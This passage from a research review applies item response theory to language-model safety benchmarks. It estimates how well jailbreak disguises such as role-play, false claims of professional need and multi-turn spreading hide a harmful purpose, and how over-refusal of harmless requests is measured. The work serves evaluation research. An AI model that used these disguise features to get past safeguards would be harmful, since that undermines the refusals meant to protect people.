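Each q indicates whether, or how much, item i has a certain feature, and each weight η is how much that feature adds to the item's difficulty. The weights are the same for all items and test-takers. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (von Davier, 2026) traces this line of work from Fischer's 1973 model to De Boeck and Wilson's general framework of 2004, in which known properties of the test-takers can also explain their abilities.

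Suppose a fit to harmful requests gives a base difficulty of −1 and adds 0.5 for a role-play, 1.0 for a claim of professional need and 1.5 for spreading the purpose over several messages. A request that claims professional need and spreads its purpose over several messages then has a difficulty of −1 + 1.0 + 1.5 = 1.5. A model with an ability of 1 would pass a plain request 88% of the time and this one 38% of the time. The evaluator can predict this before testing any model on the new request, which isn't possible with the Rasch model. For a set of 200 requests described by ten features, the fit also needs only 11 difficulty parameters instead of 200.

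The main attraction of the proposal is that the weights can also contradict the theory. If obscurity makes requests hard, features that hide the purpose should have clearly positive weights. A weight near zero for role-play would show that role-play doesn't make requests harder for these models, even if the evaluator had assumed it did.

For such a test, the features must vary independently. *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function* (De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues, 2011) uses a questionnaire on verbal aggression with this design. It crosses four frustrating situations (a bus that fails to stop, for example) with three reactions (cursing, scolding and shouting) and two modes (wanting to react and actually reacting). This gives 24 items, which 316 people answered. Because every reaction appears in every situation, the model can estimate the effect of the reaction separately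 from the effect of the situation. Collections of jailbreaks rarely have this structure. If all the role-plays are also long and all the professional claims short, a fitted model can't separate the effect of role-play from the effect of length.

Fischer's original form also assumes that the coded features account for difficulty completely. De Boeck and colleagues describe a version with an error term, which lets each item's difficulty deviate from the weighted sum. If the deviations remained large after an evaluator had coded every known way of hiding a purpose, most of the difficulty would come from something else.

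Even a clear positive weight doesn't establish that a feature hides the purpose, since the feature may only make models more willing to comply. Matched requests can separate the two effects. Suppose models refuse 84% of plain harmful requests and 16% of matched harmless ones, so that d′ is 2. Someone then puts both kinds of request in a role-play, and refusals of the harmful ones fall to 50%. If refusals of the harmless ones fall to 2%, d′ is still 2, and the role-play has made the models more willing to comply without hiding the purpose. If refusals of the harmless ones stay at 16%, d′ falls to 1, and the role-play has hidden part of the purpose. In a regression, this second effect appears as an interaction between the feature and the purpose of the request. The interaction's weight would estimate how much the feature adds to obscurity, which is closer to the proposal than any difficulty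 estimated from harmful requests alone.

### Rating the demands in advance

The linear logistic test model's weights are still estimated from one group of models' answers, so a different group could produce different weights. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues reduce this dependence by fixing the scale before any testing. The first version of their paper, from March 2025, defines 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, and describes levels for each from 0 to "5 or above". GPT-4o used these rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

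An evaluator then runs a new model on the rated questions and estimates its ability on each scale, using the procedure in Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. For each level of a demand, the evaluator keeps only the questions on which no other demand is higher and plots the share that the model answers correctly. The evaluator then fits a logistic curve to these shares, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This ability has the same meaning as θ in the Rasch model, but it doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

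The ratings predict success fairly well. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The ADeLe Team instead reports the AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it gets wrong (0.5 is guessing). GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks.

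The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and its scales are still at version 1.0. None of them covers hidden purposes. The closest, "mind modelling and social cognition", covers reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions. For example, a question about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved might rate 4 on this scale. Zhou and colleagues say their study is only about capabilities and leave "safety" demands to future work.

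Someone could write a rubric for obscurity, from 0 for a request that states its harmful purpose to 5 for one whose purpose only an expert would suspect. But the rater is also a language model, so it may miss a well-hidden purpose and rate the request as harmless instead of highly obscure. The hardest requests would then get the least accurate ratings. To avoid this, the rater would have to know the purpose in advance and judge only how well the wording hides it. Dropping questions that rate higher on another demand than on obscurity would help with incomprehension, because it would exclude ciphers and tangled stories that are harder to follow than to see through. It might also exclude most of the elaborate disguises, which tend to be demanding in several ways.

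### Allowing for too much as well as too little

More ability never hurts in any of the models so far. A tendency to be suspicious is different, since a model with too little of it helps with harmful requests and a model with too much refuses harmless ones. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose an IRT model for such tendencies, which they call propensities. Each item has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and success is likely when the propensity, written here as s, lies between them:

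P(success) = A · σ(a(s − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − s)).

The first σ falls when the propensity is too weak, and the second falls when it is too strong. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is correct because it has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless model picks the $500 option and an overcautious one takes the $10, so success requires a risk aversion between about −3 and 1.

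The factor A scales the curve so that it always reaches 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also make the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success near 0.5 at the limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second σ becomes 1 and the model reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model.

That special case covers most safety benchmarks. A model needs enough suspicion to refuse a plainly harmful request and little enough to answer a plainly harmless one, so each request sets only a minimum or a maximum. Both limits matter when the right response lies between full help and refusal. *Risk and Refusal* describes such a case in messages from suicidal users, and distinguishes refusing harmful help from refusing to engage with the person at all. A model with too little suspicion might supply dangerous details, and one with too much might end a conversation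 that the person needs.

Matched requests also produce a band if the evaluator scores each pair as one item, which a model passes only by refusing the harmful request and answering its harmless twin. Let s = −c, where c is the refusal threshold, so that a higher s means a greater readiness to refuse. The signal detection equations then put the band's limits at −(θ − b) and θ − b. The band is wide for a model that distinguishes the twins well and narrow for one that barely distinguishes them. Its width therefore depends on both the model and the request, whereas Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat the limits as properties of the item alone.

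In the earlier example, models A and B both refuse 84% of harmful requests but wrongly refuse 16% and 50% of harmless ones. If the two responses in a pair are independent, model A passes 0.84 × 0.84 = 71% of the pairs and model B passes 0.84 × 0.50 = 42%. Moving model B's threshold to its optimal position would raise its score only to 48%, the ceiling set by its discernment. The factor A would scale every such ceiling up to 100% and so remove the evidence of discernment. Scaling makes sense for the propensities that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have in mind, where an unbiased model can always find the right answer, but a model that can't see a hidden purpose can't always do that.

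Their experiments tested twelve language models on four other propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). For each propensity, they wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4.1 rate the limits of the bands. They then instructed each model to show the propensity at seven levels from −3 to +3 and estimated s from its answers.

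The correlation between the instructed and estimated levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Eight of the eleven exceptions involved introversion, for which one model, Nemo, had a correlation of only 0.12. The method can also fail to produce a usable estimate. One estimate for OpenAI's o1 was −13.68 with an error of 393, on a scale meant to run from −3 to +3. High correlations show that the estimates change when a model follows an explicit instruction, but they are weaker evidence that a model has a stable level of the trait when nobody instructs it.

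Ultracrepidarianism is the closest of the four propensities to refusal, since it concerns when to hold back an answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used it to predict success on 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. Predictions from the 18 capability demands alone had an average AUROC between 0.67 and 0.69, depending on the instructed level. Adding the rated limits for ultracrepidarianism raised the average by only about 0.02. On six other benchmarks, not designed around a propensity, adding limits for three propensities raised the AUROC by 0.019 when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark, and by a negligible 0.0015 when it had.

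*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a follow-up that covers a wider range of traits, with rubrics for 28 propensities and 8,376 questions. The propensities include risk aversion, agreeableness and the value placed on security, but not suspicion or readiness to refuse. The study tests whether a language model can read a finished question and recover its intended band, but it doesn't estimate any model's propensities. Both limits of the band matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level for 83.2%.

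In that check, every intended band runs to one end of the scale, so each question has only one way to fail, through either excess or deficiency. Bands with limits on both sides remain untested. Agreement was worst for the bands that stop at zero, where even a mild bias leads to failure, and only 8.8% and 7.7% of those matched exactly. Borderline requests would have similarly narrow limits, so ratings of how much suspicion they call for could be the least reliable, though evaluators need those ratings most.

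### Which models can deliver both parameters

The four kinds of model differ in how fully they can estimate both each request's obscurity and each language model's discernment.

| Model | What it estimates for a request | What it estimates for a language model | What it needs besides refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | Difficulty and two loadings | Two traits, once the axes are anchored | Anchor items or matched requests |
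| Conjunctive | Obscurity, and how strongly the request discourages refusal | Discernment and willingness | A separate record of recognition |
| Explanatory | The effect of each coded feature | One ability | Coded features that vary independently |
| Two-sided | The limits of a band | One propensity | Limits rated in advance |

Only the compensatory and conjunctive models can estimate both of the wanted quantities. The conjunctive model does so more directly, but its estimates can be no more accurate than the record of recognition. The compensatory model with matched requests needs only responses as data, but someone has to write pairs of requests that differ in little besides purpose. The two-sided model is better suited to measuring the refusal threshold than either of the wanted quantities.

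An explanatory model can't separate the traits by itself, but an evaluator can combine it with either of the other two models by replacing b in their formulas with the weighted sum. The evaluator could apply each of several disguises to each of several tasks, write a harmless twin for each harmful request, and ask about recognition in separate conversations. That would give two estimates of how much each disguise adds to obscurity, one from the gap in refusals between twins and one from the answers about recognition. The two methods have different weaknesses, so if they ranked the disguises in the same order, the ranking would be hard to explain by the threshold alone.

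## What fits to capability benchmarks have shown

IRT has worked best on capability benchmarks, which test skills such as mathematics or coding. A mathematics question has a right answer that doesn't depend on any developer's policy, so it is clear what a pass means. On such data, an IRT fit can succeed in three ways: it can rank models using a small number of questions, predict answers that weren't used in the fitting, and produce difficulty estimates that correspond to something real about the questions. Interpreting difficulty as obscurity depends on the third kind of success, which has the least evidence.

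### From classifiers to language models

Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016), in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, applied IRT to 128 classifiers, programs that sort data points into categories. In one dataset of 200 points, they had added random errors to a tenth of the points. The fit gave exactly those points a negative item discrimination, meaning that weak classifiers did better on them than strong ones. Because the researchers knew in advance which points were faulty, this result is evidence about what an IRT parameter means.

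The study also found that faulty data points can make ability estimates misleading. When the researchers added an artificial classifier that always matched the answer key, many other classifiers received higher ability estimates. Strong classifiers usually failed the faulty points, so matching the key on those points lowered a classifier's estimate. The artificial classifier ranked first only after the researchers removed those points.

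The second misreading is to take the guessing parameter literally, as the chance that a test-taker with no ability passes. Random guessing would succeed about 36% of the time on this dataset, but the parameter estimates for six sample points ranged from 0% to 71%. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that the parameter gives the curve more freedom to fit and has nothing to do with guessing.

Lalor, Wu and Yu brought item response theory (IRT) to language tasks in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016). They first estimated the item parameters from people's answers, but by 2019 they were using neural networks' answers. Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) used IRT on leaderboards to filter out questions that no model could solve. Two projects from 2024, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, used it to shrink benchmarks to small fixed sets of questions.

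### Ranking models from fewer questions

A fixed set gives every model the same questions, including many that are far too easy or too hard for it. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, instead choose questions for each model as the test goes on, as some computerized exams do for people. They first estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of 102 existing models. After each answer from a new model, they update its ability θ and pick the question with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much the next answer would narrow the estimate:

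I = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the predicted chance of a pass. For a given a, the value peaks when difficulty equals ability. In the earlier example with a = 1.5, the middling request has a value of 0.56 for the weaker model. The hard request has a value of only 0.10, because the weaker model would almost certainly fail it. For the stronger model, both requests have a value of 0.34.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this method, called Fluid Benchmarking, on six benchmarks, using versions of six models saved at different points in training. They had two main measures. Rank distance is how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. Fluctuation is how much the score changes from one saved version to the next. Lower is better for both.

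| Method | Rank distance, 10 questions | Rank distance, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

IRT scoring accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance, though little of that improvement remains at 500 questions. Choosing questions adaptively accounts for most of the steadiness of the scores. The fixed set of 100 questions from tinyBenchmarks predicted ranks well (a rank distance of 9.8), but its scores fluctuated more than those from 100 random questions (30.5 versus 19.8).

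Adaptive selection also avoids faulty questions, because they tend to have low discrimination (a). A random sample of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average, while an adaptive sample contained 0.01. Spagliardi and colleagues have since applied the method to safety benchmarks, where it could also select fewer of the most elaborately disguised harmful requests, because these too can have low or negative discrimination.

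Another limit is that questions none of the 102 models answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't tell them apart when a better model arrives. A set of requests with very well-hidden harmful intent would have the same problem.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted an item response model to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks and kept the 1,000 with the highest Fisher information. They then compared model rankings with the preferences of people who judged models' responses on two public websites. Among strong models, Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.24 with all the questions to 0.90 with the selected 1,000. These values are consistent with a comparison of only seven models, in which the number of pairs in the right order rose from 13 to 20 out of 21. When the comparison included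 weak models, τ rose only from 0.64 to 0.69.

Agreement of this kind helps someone who wants to rank models with little compute, but it is weak evidence of what the questions measure. Hofmann and colleagues call a small rank distance evidence of validity, but two benchmarks that both rewarded memorization would also rank models similarly.

### Predicting unseen answers

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 172 language models on 22 datasets, with 217,268 questions in all. They held back a fifth of the answers and predicted them. With one ability per model, the average AUROC was 0.83 (where 0.5 is guessing). Giving each model a separate ability for every dataset raised it to 0.87. A single ability per model therefore predicts answers fairly well, although some models are better at certain datasets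 than it implies.

Much of this success comes from differences in difficulty between questions rather than differences between models. Truong and colleagues found that predicting each answer from the question's average pass rate alone accounted for a large part of the predictive power. A fit can thus predict answers well while capturing fairly little about how models differ.

In another test, researchers estimated a model's ability from its answers to 50 questions and predicted its answers to 50 others. The Rasch model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for predictions based on the tested model's average score. The average gives every question the same chance of success, so it can't distinguish questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of knowing the questions' difficulties more than the benefit of estimating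 ability better.

These predictions require questions that other models have already answered. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a 2024 tutorial, calls this limit critical for AI, because the difficulty of a new question is unknown. One remedy is to predict difficulty from the question itself. *When AI Difficulty Is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) did this with standard regression models in several areas of AI. For language benchmarks, Truong and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to turn each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, then fitted a linear formula to predict difficulty from those numbers. The predicted difficulties predicted answers about as well as difficulties estimated from the answers themselves.

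They then trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. Its questions missed the target by only 0.12 to 0.15 on average, but this error was measured against the difficulty the formula predicted, not difficulty estimated from models' answers. They ran a better check by giving 35 models new questions for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. For the eight models that had played no part in the calibration, abilities estimated from the new questions correlated at 0.81 with abilities estimated from the original ones.

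A predictor trained on the text of requests could estimate how hard it is to recognize harmful intent in a newly disguised request before any model is tested on it. But it would also learn anything else that affects the difficulty estimates, such as alarming words.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues predicted held-back answers with 80% accuracy, compared with 71% to 72% for older ways of fitting the same four-parameter model. But they estimated four parameters per question from the answers of only 12 models. Twelve passes and fails can form only 4,096 different patterns, so many of the 41,871 questions must share a pattern, and the answers can't distinguish questions that do. Zhou, Huang and colleagues still interpreted a high guessing parameter as a possible sign that the question had leaked into training data. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that this parameter had nothing to do with guessing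 in their own data, so that interpretation needs evidence beyond the fitted parameters.

### Looking for wrong answer keys

One study did look for outside evidence. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used 114 models to search for wrong labels among 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Some questions ask for a fact or a calculation, and others ask which of several responses is best. Land and Bikel used the formula

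P(pass) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)),

where c is the chance of a pass at very low ability and d is the chance at very high ability. They fitted each question twice. Setting d to 1 assumes that the strongest models approach certain success, and setting it to 0 assumes that success fades as ability grows. If the second version fits better, stronger models are moving away from the official answer, which may therefore be wrong.

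The method flagged 874 questions. Land and Bikel checked the labels against verdicts from GPT-5.4, which weighed several strong models' opinions of each label. By that standard, 81% of the flagged questions were mislabeled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of those with a clear best answer were mislabeled. For one question, the response labeled best claimed that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

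IRT was only slightly better than counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label, a simpler method that scored 91.5% on the same measure. The IRT method also needs a varied group of models. Its precision among the 100 most suspicious questions fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

The verdicts aren't fully independent either, because strong models' disagreement with a label both triggers the flag and informs the verdict. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the results, but the remaining models could share its biases. Land and Bikel also point out that the fit can't distinguish a wrong label from a tempting mistake that strong models share. The same problem could arise with a well-disguised harmful request. If strong models miss the harmful intent and help, while weak ones refuse because of a risky word, the fit would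 flag a correctly labeled request as faulty.

### When one ability is not enough

All these fits assume that a stronger model is more likely to answer any sound question correctly. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this by sending each question 20 times to six models of increasing strength. They flagged a question if its pass rates broke the expected order by more than chance would explain, with a false-alarm rate set at 5%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they flagged 4% to 8% of questions, depending on which six models they used. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they flagged 48% to 58%.

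The choice of models mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues flagged 4% of its questions when they used six models from one family, Qwen2.5, and 28% when they used models from several families. Different developers train models to refuse in different ways, so disguised requests may well produce at least as many reversals between families.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied what lies behind such reversals. They analyzed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their latent space item response model (LSIRM) places every model and every question on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them:

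P(pass) = σ(θ − b − distance).

Suppose two models both have θ − b = 2 for some question. If one lies 0.5 from the question on the map and the other lies 2.5 from it, their chances of passing are σ(1.5) = 82% and σ(−0.5) = 38%. The Rasch and two-parameter models would give both the same chance. Only distances enter the formula, so the map's axes have no inherent meaning, and Luo and colleagues had to interpret the map by looking at which questions lay close together.

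Questions with the same correct answer often did. In the "Web of Lies" task, which has 250 yes-or-no questions, two models had opposite results:

| Model | Passed when "Yes" was correct | Passed when "No" was correct | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0% | 100% | 51% |
| calme | 91% | 92% | 92% |

The first two rows show what a model would score by always giving the same answer, which is the capability equivalent of refusing every request. In signal detection terms, BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma have a d′ of zero and extreme thresholds in opposite directions. Response bias can therefore distort a fit even when nobody disputes the right answers.

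To measure how far this explained the map, Luo and colleagues scored how strongly questions clustered by correct answer, from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete). The score was 0.96 for yes-or-no questions and 0.37 for questions with lettered options. They then added a term that lets each model do better or worse depending on which answer is correct. This lowered the score for yes-or-no questions to 0.37, or to 0.11 when the term could differ by task.

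Leaving the answer term out of the final score moved the median model 61 places in the rankings. A version of Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 questions correctly and a version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 3,239, but on 2,158 questions only one of the two was right. With the term left out, the Phi model dropped from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

Some models also do better on particular questions for reasons beyond the task and the correct answer. In a separate analysis of 100 models, Luo and colleagues gave each model its own term for every combination of task and answer, and the map still improved predictions of held-back answers in all ten trials. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the actual outcomes rose from about 70% to 72%. This small gain doesn't show how much a single-ability statistical model would miss, because the comparison started from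 a far more flexible one.

Part of the pattern comes from how evaluators score the answers. Some compare the probabilities a model gives to the option letters, and others compare those it gives to the full text of the options. Luo and colleagues tested 18 other models on 2,399 questions from four benchmarks and found that, with identical prompts, scoring by letter produced more clustering by correct answer. They then estimated each model's letter effects and removed them from its score. This moved the ranking further from the one produced by full-text scoring without letters, and the correlation between the two fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Full-text scoring isn't necessarily the true standard, but the result is a reason to be cautious about simply subtracting an estimated bias. A refusal threshold estimated from one set of requests might be no easier to remove.

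Capability researchers can also measure how consistently a model's results follow problem difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo propose a measure called generality, which is high for a system that consistently passes easy problems and fails hard ones. A model with low generality on disguised requests might be responding to something other than how well the requests hide their purpose.

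### Why good predictions don't show what difficulty means

Ranking and prediction need only numbers that reproduce the pattern of passes and fails, regardless of why the questions are hard. Models might fail one set of questions because of rare vocabulary, and another set in exactly the same pattern because of long chains of reasoning. The two fits would then have the same difficulties, abilities and predictions, and no one could tell from the passes and fails alone that they measured different things.

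Truong and colleagues predicted a model's answers fairly well from the amount of computing used to train it, with an AUROC of 0.82 for new models and new questions. They suggest, based on this result, that difficulty might measure how far a question lies from the text that models saw in training, but they leave the idea for future studies to test. More computing improves many skills at once, so the result also fits other explanations.

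The best evidence for what a parameter means comes from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, who introduced errors deliberately, and, less firmly, from Land and Bikel, who checked labels. Both groups had information about the questions from outside the fit, but they were testing whether IRT can find wrong labels, not explaining why correctly labeled questions are hard. A similar test for obscurity would be to hide the same purpose to several known degrees and check that b rises in the same order.

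### When the right answer is a policy choice

A mathematician can check a disputed label in a mathematics benchmark, but developers may reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse a borderline request, such as a question about lock-picking with no stated purpose. The benchmark's label for such a request reflects one policy, and a model passes if its response matches that policy.

A short calculation shows what this does to a fit. Suppose the other requests have already fixed the scale, and an evaluator reverses the label of one request, so that every pass becomes a fail. The chance of a pass changes from σ(a(θ − b)) to

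1 − σ(a(θ − b)) = σ(−a(θ − b)).

If a request's label is reversed, its difficulty b stays the same and its discrimination a changes sign. A request on which the strongest models follow a different policy from the benchmark would therefore look the same as a mislabeled mathematics question. An analyst who removed it would be settling a policy dispute by majority vote among the models. If the evaluator reversed the labels of many requests, the ability scale would shift, and different models could rank highest.

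Land and Bikel's audit included five groups of safety questions, most of which test whether a judge prefers the right refusal or the right helpful answer. They flagged 4% to 7% of the questions in each group. Some of the flagged questions may be mislabeled, but strong models' disagreement with the labels could also reflect rules that the models' developers chose.

Changes over time are ambiguous for the same reason. On AIR-Bench, Truong and colleagues estimated abilities between −0.63 and 0.99 for four versions of GPT-3.5 and interpreted the differences as changes in safety. A lower estimate on a mathematics benchmark would mean that a version got more answers wrong, but on AIR-Bench it could mean that a version recognized less harm or that OpenAI had decided it should refuse less.

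## Fits to safety benchmarks and the dispute over one dimension

Several research groups fitted IRT models to safety benchmarks in 2026, and they disagree about how many abilities are needed to describe how language models differ. None of them tried to measure how well requests hide their purpose, but their tables of responses are the closest to what the proposal needs. If a single ability accounts for most of the differences, that ability could be discernment, readiness to refuse, or a mixture of the two.

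### Separating models that almost always pass

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model separately to six safety benchmarks. They used published results for 77 to 82 models on four of the benchmarks and tested 29 models themselves on the other two. On every benchmark, the estimated abilities ranked the models almost exactly as the share of safe responses did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. The abilities therefore measure whatever that share measures. One of the six benchmarks, the biology part of WMDP, asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. It counts correct answers as unsafe, so a model that knew no biology would get a high "safety ability".

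The fit appears to add more information where raw scores are close together. Anthropic Red Team is a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues written by people, and 67 of the 77 models tested on it gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. The estimated abilities of those 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could be nearly five units apart.

That spread comes from very few failures. A score of 0.999 means one failure in 1,000, and a score of 0.957 means 43. If all the requests are equally hard and a = 1, the best-fitting value of θ − b is the logarithm of passes divided by failures, which is 6.9 for the stronger model and 3.1 for the weaker one. A second failure would lower the stronger model's value by 0.7, while a 44th would lower the weaker model's by only 0.02. One misjudged response can therefore change the stronger model's value about 30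 times as much as the weaker model's. Spagliardi and colleagues also count a response as unsafe unless the judge gives it the highest safety rating, so a slightly imperfect refusal can be the failure that separates two models.

A gap of five units is not a gap of five standard deviations among real models. The ability estimates assume a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which would put about 12% of models above 1.19, but 67 of the 77 are above it. The estimates are this high because the assumed difficulties also center on zero and nearly every model passes nearly every request.

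Spagliardi and colleagues report that the predicted pass rate for each request was typically within 0.04 of the observed one. They describe this as a check on the fitting, not a test on new data. Close agreement is expected, because the fit gives each request its own difficulty. SafetyBench, another of the six benchmarks, has 11,435 questions but only 29 models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that psychometricians developed the standard estimation methods for human testing, and that AI benchmark data often depart from those conditions.

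Spagliardi and colleagues say that their item parameters are specific to the models tested, and they warn against reading them as intrinsic properties of the items. This is the most serious warning for the proposal, because obscurity is meant to be a property of the request.

Their results on choosing requests adaptively are relevant to whether safety has more than one dimension. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen requests out of 5,694 ranked new models much as the full benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. On SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety, the adaptive method reached only 0.82 after 3,000 questions, while random selection reached 0.90 after about 556, possibly because SafetyBench tests several abilities. The adaptive method favors sharply discriminating questions, which may mostly test one of those abilities, while a random sample covers them all. Spagliardi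 and colleagues concede that safety may not be a single trait, since a model could resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions planted in a document.

### Requests at the edge of what a model refuses

Harder requests would reduce the bunching at the top. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, describe a method for producing and calibrating them, called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. For harmful requests it works as follows:

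1. Take 875 base requests, mostly from published benchmarks, and generate 500 candidates by combining base requests with up to three modifications that tend to make refusal less likely.
2. Send each candidate 40 times to each of nine reference models and count the refusals.
3. Keep the candidates that at least one of the nine refuses between 20% and 80% of the time. This left 293.
4. Fit the Rasch model, and hold the resulting difficulties fixed when a new model takes the test.
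5. If the new model's ability lies outside the range of the nine, search for further requests that it refuses about half the time, and calibrate those on the nine models as well.

The 40 repetitions give each cell of the table a refusal rate instead of a single pass or fail, which makes it easier to distinguish chance variation from a real departure from the Rasch model. Difficulty on this scale is not the same as how well a request hides its harmful purpose, because some of the many kinds of modification put pressure on the model without hiding anything. But an evaluator could run the same procedure with modifications chosen only to hide the purpose.

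Wang and colleagues measured over-refusal on a separate scale, built from harmless requests that sound risky. They then placed five new models on both scales, where zero is the average of the nine reference models. The last two columns below come from the signal detection equations for matched requests, in which passing a harmful request depends on θ − c and passing a harmless one depends on θ + c. Discernment (θ) is therefore half the sum of the two abilities, and the threshold (c) is half the difference.

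| Model | Ability to refuse harmful requests | Ability to answer harmless requests | Implied discernment θ | Implied threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 3.60 | −2.20 | 0.70 | −2.90 |
| phi-4 | 2.19 | −0.25 | 0.97 | −1.22 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1.78 | −1.18 | 0.30 | −1.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.28 |
| granite-4.1-8b | 0.30 | −0.54 | −0.12 | −0.42 |

If an average reference model refuses a harmful request half the time, Falcon-H1R would refuse it 97% of the time. But if the average reference model answers a harmless request half the time, Falcon-H1R would answer it only 10% of the time. Falcon-H1R, phi-4 and Olmo-3 differ little in discernment on the implied figures, although their abilities on the harmful scale range from 1.02 to 3.60. These figures were calculated for this comparison and are rough, because the harmful and harmless requests are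 not matched and the two scales may not share a unit.

The estimates for very cautious models are also less reliable than their small standard errors suggest. The most cautious reference model has an ability of 1.05 on the harmful scale. When Wang and colleagues added requests that Falcon-H1R refused about half the time, they had to estimate the difficulty of these requests from nine models that would seldom refuse them. Adding the requests lowered Falcon-H1R's estimated ability from 3.60 to 3.28.

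DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the reference models, fits the harmful scale poorly. The search found requests that it refused about half the time, but the Rasch model, fitted to all nine models, predicted an average refusal rate of 83% for them. DeepSeek often complied with requests that were fairly easy to refuse, judging by the other models' responses. A preliminary check of the Rasch model's residuals found no strong second dimension, though data from nine models can reveal only a few dimensions.

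### The case for one dimension

The main evidence for a single dimension comes from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Their main dataset, MultiJail, contains 315 requests in ten languages. They tested 16 models from five developers, most of them at four randomness settings, for 61 configurations. Each configuration responded to each request ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million responses.

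They extend the two-parameter model to allow for language:

P(safe) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]).

Here θ is the configuration's general ability to respond safely, and δ adjusts it for the language of the request. The difficulty of the request in English is b, the extra difficulty of the language as a whole is γ, and any further difficulty of this request in this language is τ. For English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

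The term τ measures differential item functioning, which occurs when test-takers of equal ability have different chances of passing an item because they belong to different groups. For example, a mathematics question about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for equally able pupils who have. Zhang and colleagues apply the same comparison to versions of a request in different languages. Suppose a = 1, θ = 1, δ = 0 and b = −1. The configuration then responds safely to the English request 88% of the time. A language effect of γ = 0.3 lowers this to 85%, and adding a request-specific effect of τ = 1.5 then lowers it to 55%.

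Adding 0.5 to every τ in a language and subtracting 0.5 from its γ leaves every probability unchanged, so the responses alone can't determine the split between γ and τ. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor requests whose difficulty varied relatively little between languages and assumed τ was close to zero for them.

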